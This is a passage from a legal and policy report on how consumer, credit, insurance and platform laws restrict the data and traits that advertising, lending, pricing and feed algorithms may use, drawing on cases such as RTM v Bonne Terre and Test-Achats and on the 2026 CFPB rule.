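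The Commission's guidelines give examples of illegal systems, such as a talking toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, a system that targets older people with deceptive offers, and an algorithm that finds people in poor postcodes who are in a dire financial situation and shows them ads for predatory loans. But a bank may use age or economic situation to advertise mortgages and ordinary loans if it follows the rules on finance, data and consumers. Both lenders might feed the same postcode to the same kind of model, but they differ in what they sell and what happens to the borrower.

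### The proposed new test

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation that would repeal the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. The proposal keeps the directive's general clause and its rules on misleading and aggressive practices.

The new Article 5(3), however, changes the vulnerability test. It replaces "infirmity" with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds any specific "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The added words come from the old rule on aggressive practices. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome the change as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging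 to a category. They also point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. A feed could then distort someone's behavior just by keeping her there, even if she never buys anything.

If Parliament and the member states adopt this wording, the text itself will cover the widow, so she will not have to depend on guidance. The phrase "of such gravity" still sets a high threshold, which bereavement and the threat of eviction seem to meet. A teenager's brief low mood probably does not, although the Commission's 2021 guidance used a teenager's mood as an example. Someone who is merely susceptible to countdown timers would not qualify, because they have suffered no misfortune.

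### Marketing to a problem gambler

The English case *RTM v Bonne Terre* tested whether a consumer's vulnerability could make a company's use of their data unlawful even if the company did not know they were vulnerable. RTM, whose name the courts withheld, was a problem gambler who bet with Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company profiled him and sent him targeted marketing. He sued under data protection law, saying the marketing had led him to gamble and lose more.

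The company argued mainly that RTM had consented. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner in 2017, and company records showed that he had ticked the boxes under a new privacy notice in April 2018. He said that if he ticked them, it was to make the material go away. In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for him in the High Court. She accepted that he had wanted the marketing, and perhaps craved it, but found that his gambling problem had compromised his autonomy so much that he had not consented freely, and that the company's cookies and direct marketing were therefore unlawful.

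Her ruling would have come close to a hidden ban on using addicts' data as an input. A betting firm could have designed its consent form carefully and still broken the law whenever an addict ticked the box.

The company won its appeal on 21 April 2026. In the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, Lord Justice Warby held that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box, and is tested objectively. A company must show that it offered a free choice and clear information. It does not have to show what was in the customer's mind or whether he was vulnerable. Warby reasoned that no company could comply with the High Court's test, because any customer might have an addiction the company cannot know about. He also saw no way to confine that test to gambling. Sellers of alcohol would face the same risk, and so would any firm whose customer ticked a box because a blackmailer told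 him to.

The company and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had both proposed a compromise in which addiction would count against consent if the company knew or ought to have known of it. The court also rejected this, since it would require judges to examine two states of mind instead of one. But Warby suggested that the company's knowledge might still matter, because it might not be "fair" to process someone's data when the company knew or should have known that something had overborne his will. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), a law firm commentary, suggests that these side remarks may have made a different line of argument possible. The company's lawyer had also accepted at trial that a gambling firm cannot rely on its own "legitimate interests", the usual alternative to consent, to market to someone it has grounds to know is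 a problem gambler.

The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, where RTM's claims of unfair processing remain undecided. Slaughter and May's *Sky Betting case update* noted that a further appeal was possible.

Proving what a company should have known is difficult. In the Court of Appeal's *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the main question was whether Betfair knew or ought to have known that its customer Lee Gibson was a problem gambler. Gibson pointed to the size of his losses, how often he bet, his frustration when checks blocked his account, and financial details he had given the company. Capital Law's *Court dismisses appeal against Betfair* reports that the judges upheld a finding that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known. A model that predicts who will respond to a bonus could use the same losses and betting patterns. A company can therefore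 hold evidence of an addiction in its data, and profit from it, without knowing of the addiction in the sense that the courts require.

### The vulnerability paradox

Industry groups object that rules to protect vulnerable people will make companies spy on them. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with many corporate members, argues that an ad may harm only people who are fighting an addiction, and that health and money troubles come and go. To avoid showing the ad to the wrong person at the wrong time, CIPL says, a company would have to keep collecting or inferring facts about everyone's health, finances and psychology. This would clash with data minimization, the GDPR principle that companies should process no more personal data than they need. CIPL adds that companies might hesitate to adopt privacy technology that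 would stop them from checking who is vulnerable. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications firms, made a similar case a month before the Commission published its proposal.

The final proposal contains a partial answer. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes, its articles on personalized ads and prices expressly do not oblige traders to process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. That removes the duty to look, but CIPL's worry is about incentives, and a nervous company may look anyway. (A company that would rather not be responsible has the opposite incentive, to avoid finding out.)

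Another reply is that the general consumer tests rarely require identifying anyone. A betting company can foresee that some of its customers are addicts without knowing which ones, just as a toy shop knows that children will see its window. In *RTM*, Warby likewise accepted that the kinds of people a company deals with may affect how plainly it has to write its consent notices. The company can use simpler language with all its customers, or stop sending any of them bonus offers at 3 a.m. CIPL prefers a similar remedy. It wants lawmakers to define unfair practices precisely, including "exploitative engagement loops", and to drop the new category of vulnerable people.

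Rules that apply to everyone also take bonus offers away from customers who were in no danger. And some protections, such as blocking betting ads only for addicts, require knowing who the addicts are. The paradox is therefore a strong argument against a duty to spare particular people, but a much weaker one against a duty not to pick them out. A company can often meet the second duty by giving the system less data or a less harmful objective. As with Target's coupons, though, a model trained on responses may pick these people out without labeling them.

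CIPL also considers new rules redundant because Article 9 of the GDPR already restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health data. That is a fair point about a diagnosis, but Article 9 does not cover an overdraft.

### Conduct, not inputs

In terms of the four kinds of ban, these doctrines are mostly effect bans, and none of them lists features an engineer must delete. Under the EU directive, the British act and the FTC's two tests, whether a practice is lawful depends on its effect or likely effect on people. A regulator can step in before anyone has lost money, but only once there is a practice to examine. The AI Act prohibits systems in advance, but whether it prohibits a given system also depends on effects, namely distortion and significant harm. The Commission's 2021 examples come closest to a use ban, because the lender acts unfairly by using its knowledge of a man's credit history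 to exploit him.

These laws allow a payday lender to store customers' overdraft data, train a model on it and use it to offer cheaper loans. The lender could break any of these laws if it used the same data to find people desperate enough to accept a ruinous loan, but to prove a violation, someone would have to show what the offer did, or was likely to do, to the people who received it.

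## What happened when credit and insurance law banned traits?

Credit law names the traits it protects. The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and widened the list in 1976. Under the current text, govinfo's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, a creditor may not discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction because of an applicant's

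- race, color, religion or national origin
- sex or marital status
- age, provided the applicant can legally sign a contract
- income from a public assistance program
- good-faith use of rights under the federal consumer credit laws, such as disputing an error in a credit report.

The last two entries are unusual. The entry on public assistance is the closest the list comes to banning the use of financial hardship. The entry on legal rights protects something people do, and without it a model trained to maximize profit might well learn that customers who complain are expensive to keep. The list leaves out disability and health, though a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, restricts lenders' use of medical information.

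### A different rule for each trait

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. One section of the regulation, CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, treats some traits very differently from others.

| Trait | A lender may not | A lender may |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, national origin, sex | Consider it in any aspect of the transaction | Consider it where another law permits or requires this |
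| Marital status | Hold married and unmarried applicants to different standards | Check whether a spouse has rights in the collateral |
| Age | Count it against people aged 62 or over | Score it in a statistically sound system, or favor people aged 62 or over |
| Public assistance | Discount the income because of its source | Ask how long the payments are likely to last |
| Having children | Use group statistics to predict that someone will have children and earn less | Consider how likely the applicant's own income is to continue |
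| Immigration status | Use it to discriminate by national origin | Distinguish a permanent resident from a student on a temporary visa |

A credit scorecard may use age, but it must give applicants aged 62 or older at least as many points as its most favored younger group. If it gives 20 points to applicants in their twenties and 35 to those in their forties, the most favored group under 62, a 70-year-old must get at least 35. Lenders may also use one scorecard for people in their twenties and another for everybody else. If they build a separate card for the elderly, the CFPB treats the system as scoring age, and the same minimum applies. The rule is stricter for loan officers who decide by hand. They may not reject anyone for being old, but they may ask whether a retiree's income will last as long as the loan.

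Regulation B also bans one proxy by name. A lender may not consider whether the telephone directory lists a number under the applicant's name, although it may consider whether there is a telephone in the home. Directories commonly listed a couple's number under the husband's name, so a missing listing could just mean that the applicant was a married woman. The ban is easy to follow because it names a specific feature, but this method only covers proxies that someone has noticed and written into the rule.

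Some of the rules are hard to reconcile with machine learning. A model that predicts default relies almost entirely on statistics about other people, but a lender that considers income from part-time work, alimony or a pension must judge its reliability from the applicant's actual circumstances, not from statistics about a group.

Lenders generally may not ask about race or sex, so the act restricts collecting this information as well as using it. Mortgages are the main exception, because federal law requires mortgage lenders to record these traits for monitoring.

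### The effects test

From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B also allowed for an *effects test*, the credit version of disparate impact. A lender could defend a neutral practice that harmed one group more than others if the practice met a legitimate business need and no less harmful practice could reasonably meet that need as well. The old official commentary gave the example of requiring a minimum income for an overdraft line. Such a rule might reject more women than men, but it would probably be lawful if income predicted repayment of that kind of credit.

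The business defense affected how people build models. Suppose a lender's model uses 40 features, and its analysts find that dropping "years at current address" leaves its predictions just as accurate while halving the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants. Keeping the feature was a legal risk under the effects test, but it isn't under a pure use ban, provided that nobody chose the feature because of race. This matters because a model can produce racial gaps even without a race field, as Talia Gillis found in her simulation of mortgage lending.

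### The 2026 rule

The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the act contains no such test. The new commentary still covers proxies, but only those "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

A lender that picks ZIP codes to avoid Black applicants still breaks the law. If a model arrives at much the same ZIP codes on its own while looking for people who repay, the lender probably does not. The case is harder when the lender's staff discover the pattern later and leave it alone, because knowing about an effect is different from intending it. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which explains the rule, leaves it to the courts to decide what statistics would be enough to prove intent.

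The credit act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and gave great weight to that act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to a result. The credit act has no comparable phrase, so the CFPB concluded that it covers only disparate treatment.

Critics reply that in the same case the Court also allowed impact claims under a section of the housing act that lacks such words. The CFPB answers that this section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if impact claims did not exist. Critics also cite a 1976 Senate report, in which the committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices and named *Griggs*, the employment case that founded the doctrine. The CFPB replies that a committee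 report cannot add words to a statute. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the credit act allows impact claims. Two appeals courts have assumed that it does, and two have found that it does, though with little analysis. The Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center finds it hard to believe that regulators and courts misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for 50 years under presidents of both parties. That history is some evidence for their reading, but it doesn't settle what the statute's words mean.

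The CFPB fears that lenders worried about unequal results will start considering race when they design their policies, which the act was meant to stop. It adds that balancing results by race may violate the Constitution, and that the threat of liability could discourage lenders from using AI models to reach more borrowers. Opponents of the proposal, who wrote most of the roughly 64,500 comments on it, answered that the agency had given no examples of lenders behaving this way. They also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when software makes the decision.

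The CFPB is right that a lender can't run an effects test unless someone knows or estimates applicants' race, as Meta does for its housing ads. But a lender can use those estimates to compare two models and then score every applicant with a model that has no access to race. The main disagreement is over whether this counts as treating people by race. No applicant gets a different score because of her own race, but the lender chose the model partly for its racial results. The critics have the better argument about proof, because a rule about intent can do little about a pattern that no one designed.

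Two other changes in the rule are relevant to systems that choose whom to approach. Regulation B used to bar acts and practices that would discourage people, on a prohibited basis, from applying for credit. That ban now covers only words and images, and a message that encourages one group no longer counts as discouraging people outside its intended audience. NCLC predicts that lenders will use this freedom online to show their best loans to a preselected audience and steer other people towards subprime products. A lender that did this on purpose could still face claims under housing, civil rights or state law.

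The rule also limits helpful uses of traits. For-profit lenders that run special credit programs for groups that have had trouble borrowing may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. If a program uses another protected trait, the lender must have evidence that each borrower would have been refused credit without the program because of that trait.

### The lawsuits and the laws that remain

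The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026, together with the nonprofit Rise Economy and two firms that test lenders' models for bias, BLDS and SolasAI. They did not ask the judge to suspend the revised rule in the meantime, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, and according to the blog, an appeal is likely whoever wins. The National Urban League and a group of community development corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, challenging the same three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The revised rule applies to lenders while the cases continue.

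The FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The housing department proposed in January to repeal its disparate-impact rules. But it cannot repeal the Fair Housing Act, so borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home loans.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, much now depends on the state. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, says that courts and agencies have read New York's and Illinois's fair lending laws to allow disparate-impact claims. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil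 rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The same month, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reported the lenders' claim that the state is pushing them into race-conscious choices, which is also the CFPB's objection.

A national bank therefore has good reason to keep testing its models. Borrowers can also sue under the credit act itself and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading of it, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's view of a statute.

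### Who gained from the credit bans?

Lending remains unequal half a century after the law banned lenders from using certain traits. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues compared the interest rates of American mortgage borrowers. They used loans with a government-backed guarantee that protects the lender against default, so differences in risk should not explain differences in the rate. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more, by a total of over $450 million a year. Rouzer cites a finding that applicants of color were refused mortgages more often than white applicants even after allowing for credit score, income and loan size. Both results show that discrimination, or something very like it, survived the ban, but we can't tell from them how large the gaps would have been without it.

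A ban can also hurt the people it was written to protect. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), by Stephanie Kelley, Anton Ovchinnikov and colleagues, used non-mortgage loan records to compare credit models trained under different legal regimes, including one that lets the lender use sex and one that does not. Women in the data repaid more reliably than men with otherwise similar records. A model trained without sex as an input rated these women as risky as the men and refused more of them than it should have. In this case the ban moved credit from women to men and slightly reduced the lender's profit. The same ban would help women if they repaid less reliably than otherwise similar men.

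### Europe's ban on sources

A newer EU rule, the consumer credit directive (Directive 2023/2225), restricts where a lender's information may come from. It has applied since 20 November 2026. Article 18 requires a lender to check that a borrower can repay, using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. That information may not include special category data, and under the article social networks do not count as an external source.

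A lender therefore may not mark down an applicant for belonging to a diabetes group on Facebook, both because membership reveals special category data about her health and because the information comes from a social network. Nor may it mark her down because her online friends are bad at paying their debts. Debt is not special category data, so a ban on traits would miss this case, but the ban on sources covers it. An auditor can check compliance with the source ban by asking where the data came from, without deciding what a list of friends reveals.

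Bank statements are a harder case because they show income and spending but may also show payments to a church, a trade union or a cancer clinic. Removing the recipients' names would help, though regular payments of a certain size can still be revealing. Sex and age are not special category data, so Article 18 leaves them to equality law. The article also covers only the assessment of creditworthiness, so a lender's advertising model, which determines who sees the loan offer, has to comply with other rules.

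The directive sets a time limit on insurers' use of one trait, a past cancer diagnosis, in policies tied to loans. Lenders often require or sell these policies, which repay the loan if the borrower dies or falls ill. Lawmakers accepted that the diagnosis predicts risk, but member states must stop insurers from using it after a set period, which can be no longer than 15 years from the end of treatment.

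### When risk is the product

Insurers have a stronger argument for using traits than shops or social networks do. An insurer's main cost is paying claims, so a trait that predicts claims also predicts what a policy will cost to supply. American state laws have long banned "unfair discrimination" in insurance, but this usually means charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. Under that definition, it is fair to charge a group more if its members cost more to insure.

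An invented example shows what happens when a predictive trait is banned. Two groups of equal size have expected claims of $400 and $800 a year. An insurer that can tell them apart charges $400 and $800, ignoring overheads. If it has to charge everyone the same, the price is $600, and each low-risk customer in effect pays $200 towards the costs of a high-risk one. But some low-risk customers may decide that $600 is too much. If half of them leave, the average cost of those who remain is

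(1/3 × $400) + (2/3 × $800) = $667

and the next price rise may drive out more of them. Economists call this *adverse selection*. It is weaker where the law makes people buy insurance, as it does for most drivers, because they cannot leave the market altogether.

A shop that stops using race to set shoe prices doesn't have this problem, because a customer's race doesn't change what the shoes cost the shop. The insurers' argument therefore doesn't carry over to most behavior-optimizing systems. Where it does apply, it shows that someone will pay for the ban and that lawmakers should find out who, but not that a predictive trait should be allowed.

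### Sex and the Test-Achats ruling

A 2004 European directive on equal treatment required insurers to stop using sex to set prices and benefits, but let member states continue to allow the practice where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The exception had no end date. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organization, challenged the Belgian law that relied on it.

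On 1 March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the exception without disputing the statistics. It reasoned that the directive was based on the principle that men and women are in comparable situations, and that an exception that could last forever worked against the directive's aim and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The exception ended on 21 December 2012, and new contracts from that date had to have unisex prices.

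The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling addressed proxies for sex. They allowed insurers to charge more for cars with powerful engines, even though men drive more of them, because engine size is itself a risk factor. They did not allow motor insurers to base prices on a driver's height or weight. Insurers could still target advertising by sex, so a company could try to attract a higher proportion of women. Actuaries have since developed pricing formulas that average sex out of the result.

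Who gained from unisex pricing depended on the product. Young men had paid more for car insurance because they crash more, so the change favored them at the expense of young women. Women had paid less for life insurance because they live longer, and they lost that advantage. Their longer lives had also meant smaller payments from annuities, which provide an income for life in return for a lump sum, so they stood to gain there.

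In Britain, men paid an average of £27 a year more than women for car insurance before the ban and £101 more four years after it, the Guardian reported in January 2017, using figures from the comparison site Confused.com. The gap could widen even if insurers obeyed the ban. A man and a woman who entered identical details should have received the same quote, but the averages compare people with different cars, mileages, jobs and driving records. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, found that insurers had repriced occupations for young drivers in ways that favored jobs mostly done by women. The averages don't show how much of the change came from proxies for sex such as occupation and how much from men's choice of car.

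Customers can also undo part of a ban's effect through the contracts they choose. Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild modeled a ban on sex-based prices for British annuities in *Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation* (2009), before the court's ruling. The ban would move money from men to women, but the transfer could fall by as much as half if insurers could offer a menu of annuities instead of a single kind. People who expected long lives would tend to choose different contracts from those who did not, which would reveal their risk without the insurer needing to know anyone's sex. These figures come from a simulation, but any company that can design a menu of offers can use the same mechanism.

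### Genes and health

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids American health insurers to use genetic information to decide whom to cover or how much to charge. The act's definition of genetic information includes relatives' test results and family medical history, so an insurer cannot avoid the ban by asking about a customer's mother. The act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, but Florida extended the ban to all three in 2020.

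The gap exists because customers may know more than the insurer. In *Genetic Adverse Selection* (2010), Emily Oster and colleagues studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Those who carried the mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. This is strong evidence that people act on what they know about their genes. But Huntington's is an extreme case, because the mutation makes the disease close to certain, while most genetic tests reveal only a small difference in risk.

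Adverse selection does not always make a market collapse. In 1993 New York required insurers to charge small employers the same price regardless of their workers' age, sex or health. In *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?* (2002), Thomas Buchmueller and John DiNardo compared New York with Pennsylvania, which had no such reform, and Connecticut, which had a milder one. They found no sign that New York's rules had caused coverage in small firms to collapse. But many more people ended up in plans that limited their choice of doctor.

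The Affordable Care Act later applied a less strict version nationwide. Since 2014, insurers selling individual and small-group plans have been allowed to vary prices only by age, tobacco use, location and family size. Here too the law caps the influence of some traits without removing it, so insurers may charge the oldest adults up to three times as much as the youngest, and smokers up to one and a half times as much as nonsmokers. Congress added subsidies, which help keep healthy people in the market, so taxpayers cover part of the cost of the ban.

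### Colorado's test of results

Colorado took a different approach in 2021 because insurers had begun to buy data that did not explicitly identify protected traits. Its law applies to *external consumer data*, meaning information that supplements or replaces an insurer's traditional factors. The law's examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchasing habits, education and occupation. Insurers may use such data, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression.

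Colorado's statute bans uses of data based on their effects, but it accepts risk as a justification. To count as unfair discrimination, the use of the data must correlate with a protected trait, it must lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome must go beyond what the insurer's losses and costs reasonably explain. Suppose a shopping-habits score raises Black customers' premiums by an average of 12 percent, while their expected claims are 4 percent higher. The score would be hard to defend because premiums rose by more than the expected claims explain. If expected claims were also 12 percent higher, the insurer would have a good defense.

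Since November 2023, the state's insurance division has required life insurers to keep an inventory of their external data and models and to set up a system to oversee them. It extended these duties to car and health insurers in 2025. Its September 2023 draft of a testing rule for life insurance shows how a regulator might check results. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race from name and address, then compare approval rates and premiums across races while holding factors such as age and tobacco use constant. An insurer that found a statistically significant gap of five percentage points in approvals, or five percent in premiums, would have to look for the variables that caused it. Errors in the race estimates would tend to hide real gaps, and because the threshold is fixed, companies would know how large a gap they could leave uninvestigated.

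### The ban on charging loyal customers more

Insurance law comes closest to regulating a behavior-optimizing system in its treatment of *price optimization*. Suppose two drivers have the same car, driving record and expected claims. The first compares prices every year. The second has renewed for nine years without looking elsewhere, and a model predicts that he will stay even if his premium rises by 8 percent. An insurer that optimizes its prices raises the second driver's premium but not the first's.

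In October 2014, Maryland's insurance regulator told companies to stop using price optimization, and more than a dozen states followed. California's notice defined the practice as taking into account a person's or group's willingness to pay more than others. Most of the states did not need a new statute, because their laws already tied premiums to risk and expenses. In a 2015 white paper, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, listed inputs that should not change a customer's price without a basis in cost. They included sensitivity to price and the tendency to shop around, ask questions or complain.

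No discrimination law protects these traits, and two of them are strong signs of who is easy to exploit. The insurers' usual defense, that bans cause adverse selection, also fails here. A driver's patience with price rises doesn't make him more likely to crash, so the regulators could ban its use without causing the ordinary kind of adverse selection or forcing careful drivers to subsidize careless ones.

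In 2020, The Markup and Consumer Reports analyzed a pricing plan that the insurer Allstate had filed in Maryland, with records for about 93,000 customers. Allstate had calculated new premiums based on risk, but the plan moved customers only part of the way towards them. Some people who already paid the most would have faced increases of up to 20 percent, while people who were owed a reduction would have received half a percent at most. Maryland rejected the plan, so these changes did not take effect there. Regulators had to see individual results because the written plan could be mistaken for a gentle way of phasing in new prices.

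Britain pursued a similar aim by regulating only prices. The Financial Conduct Authority found that six million home and motor insurance customers were paying high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk. Since January 2022, insurers may not charge a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one, though they may still predict who will stay. The regulator expected customers to save £4.2 billion over ten years. People who used to switch every year pay for part of this, because insurers have less reason to offer cheap first-year prices when they cannot recover the discount from loyal customers.

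## Which inputs are already closed to advertising, feeds and pricing?

Credit law works from a list of protected traits, but most of the newer rules for ads, feeds and shop prices don't. The EU's advertising rules bar the use of special category data. New York and California have passed laws that bar feeds from using nearly all the data a platform has about a minor, and other American laws forbid shops from using almost any personal data to set prices. Almost none of these rules were in effect before 2023, and some are not yet in force or are only proposals.

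### Ads on online platforms

The Digital Services Act, or DSA, is the EU's main law on online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Its Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data. This ban has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. The GDPR often allows a company to use such data if the person explicitly consents, but Article 26(3) has no exception for consent. A user with diabetes therefore can't opt in to ads based on her diagnosis.

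Article 28(2) gives minors broader protection. If a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, it may not choose her ads by profiling her at all. It can still show an ad for football boots next to a football video, because that choice depends only on the video.

Suppose a platform knows that a 40-year-old man attends a mosque, takes insulin, has three payday loans and lost his father last month. Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act bars the platform from using his mosque attendance or insulin use to target ads to him, but not his loans or his father's death. If he were 15 and the platform knew it, Article 28(2) would bar it from using any of the four, or even ordinary personal data such as his taste in sneakers.

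Both articles apply to the ads a platform shows, so they cover its delivery model as well as the advertiser's choice of audience. Facebook's early settlements restricted only the advertiser's choice.

How much inference Article 26(3) forbids depends on what counts as special category data, and the EU's Court of Justice has read that term broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner can disclose sexual orientation, so the name gets the same protection as an explicit statement. In 2024 it held in *Lindenapotheke* that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even if the customer might be buying for someone else. On that reading, Target's pregnancy score would almost certainly be health data in the EU, so a platform could not use it to pick ads. The rulings don't settle whether a model may pick out the same shoppers without producing such a score.

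The two articles also cover only online platforms, which store and publish material for their users. They don't cover a shop that sells only its own goods or a newspaper whose only user content is a comment section, and small companies are mostly exempt. A platform doesn't have to collect more data to find out who is a minor, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 19 may keep getting ads based on profiling.

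### Political ads

The EU's regulation on political advertising, whose main rules have applied since October 2025, restricts the use of personal data to target or deliver online political ads. The organization responsible must have collected the data from the person herself, and she must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling with special category data even if she agrees. It also forbids using the personal data of anyone known to be at least a year below voting age to target or deliver these ads.

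A party may therefore show an ad about rents to a supporter who gave it her email address and ticked a separate consent box. It may not buy a list of tenants from a data broker, and it may not pick out Catholics even if they consented. The regulation covers delivery techniques as well as targeting, so a party can't get around it by choosing a wide audience and letting the platform's model find the Catholics.

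Google and Meta, two of the largest sellers of online advertising, stopped selling political ads in the EU before the regulation took effect and blamed its demands. As a result, nobody can observe how the regulation would have worked on their platforms.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the DSA's two bans to traders in general, including shops and newspapers. It would forbid them from targeting ads through profiling that uses special category data, or through profiling anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor. Platforms already covered by the DSA's bans would remain under the DSA's rules.

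The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment, the study that accompanies a proposal, went further and included a ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities more generally. That ban does not appear in Article 12, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. The article would not protect the man with the payday loans, whichever company was advertising to him.

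Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a critical analysis for the German news site netzpolitik.org, writes that advertisers could still sort adults by, for example, whether they are rich or poor, have children, shop compulsively or think of themselves as losers. He would ban tracking and profiling for advertising altogether and let companies advertise by context. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness may change how a person responds to commercial pressure. None of these is special category data unless it also reveals something like an illness.

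The general rules on unfair practices and the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities cover part of this gap, but both depend on an ad's effects. The missing ban would have let a regulator object to the targeting itself. The proposal's article on prices protects vulnerable adults without making traders look for them, so a fear that companies would have to spy on their customers doesn't explain the omission very well.

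### Inferring emotions and beliefs

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, forbid certain inferences rather than inputs. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as face or voice, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

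The ban on inferring emotions in Article 5(1)(f) applies only in workplaces and schools. It affects few commercial systems, because most people use feeds and shops elsewhere. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a call center may not track emotion in its employees' voices, but it may detect anger in its customers' voices. The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes typing rhythm but not the words a person types. A chatbot used in a school could therefore infer sadness from a pupil's messages without breaking this article.

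Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act applies everywhere and can cover advertising. One example in the guidelines is a system that guesses users' sexual orientation from the photos they share on a social network and chooses their ads accordingly. The ban would not cover the same guess made from pages they liked, because likes are not biometric data, but the DSA would still forbid using that guess for ads. The ban's list of traits also omits health, so it doesn't cover software that looks for signs of illness in a face, though that software has to comply with other laws.

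Brazil has gone further for children. Its 2025 law on children online, often called the ECA Digital, took effect in March 2026 and applies to digital services aimed at minors or likely to attract them. It forbids companies to use profiling to target commercial advertising at minors, and separately forbids emotional analysis for that purpose, whether companies infer the emotion from a face or a text message. Companies also may not build behavioral profiles of minors for advertising, even from group data or from data they obtained while checking someone's age. Without the rule on age checks, a company that scans a child's face to estimate her age could reuse the scan for advertising.

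The leaked Facebook document about teenagers who felt "stressed" or "useless" is a good test of these laws. An advertiser who targeted those teenagers by mood would break Brazil's law, and also the DSA if the platform knew they were minors. The AI Act's emotion ban would not apply, because the teenagers were not at work or in class and the software may only have read their posts. If the users were adults, the main question in Europe would be whether a low mood counts as health data. A diagnosis of depression clearly does, but it is less clear that one bad evening does.

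### Feeds for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, forbid companies to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed by its inputs, so neither requires proof that it is addictive. With some exceptions, a feed qualifies if it uses information associated with the user or the user's device to recommend, select or prioritize posts shared by users.

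The exceptions determine what a feed can still use. Broadly, they include:

- the accounts and groups that the minor has chosen to follow
- a search term, if the service does not keep it linked to her
- her privacy and accessibility settings, and technical facts about her device
- signals that she is a minor.

The law bars every personal input except those it specifically allows, rather than listing banned traits. For a 15-year-old, a feed such as X's could show posts from the accounts she follows, newest first, but could not rank them by what she had liked or lingered on. If she searched for "how to get over a breakup", the service could show her results but could not use that search to fill her feed with posts about breakups the next morning.

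Most bans on traits require an engineer to work out whether data such as scrolling at 3 a.m. reveal insomnia or depression. This method avoids that difficulty because the law closes the scrolling data whatever they reveal. It also covers clicks and pauses, which Nissenbaum's theory of privacy handles badly.

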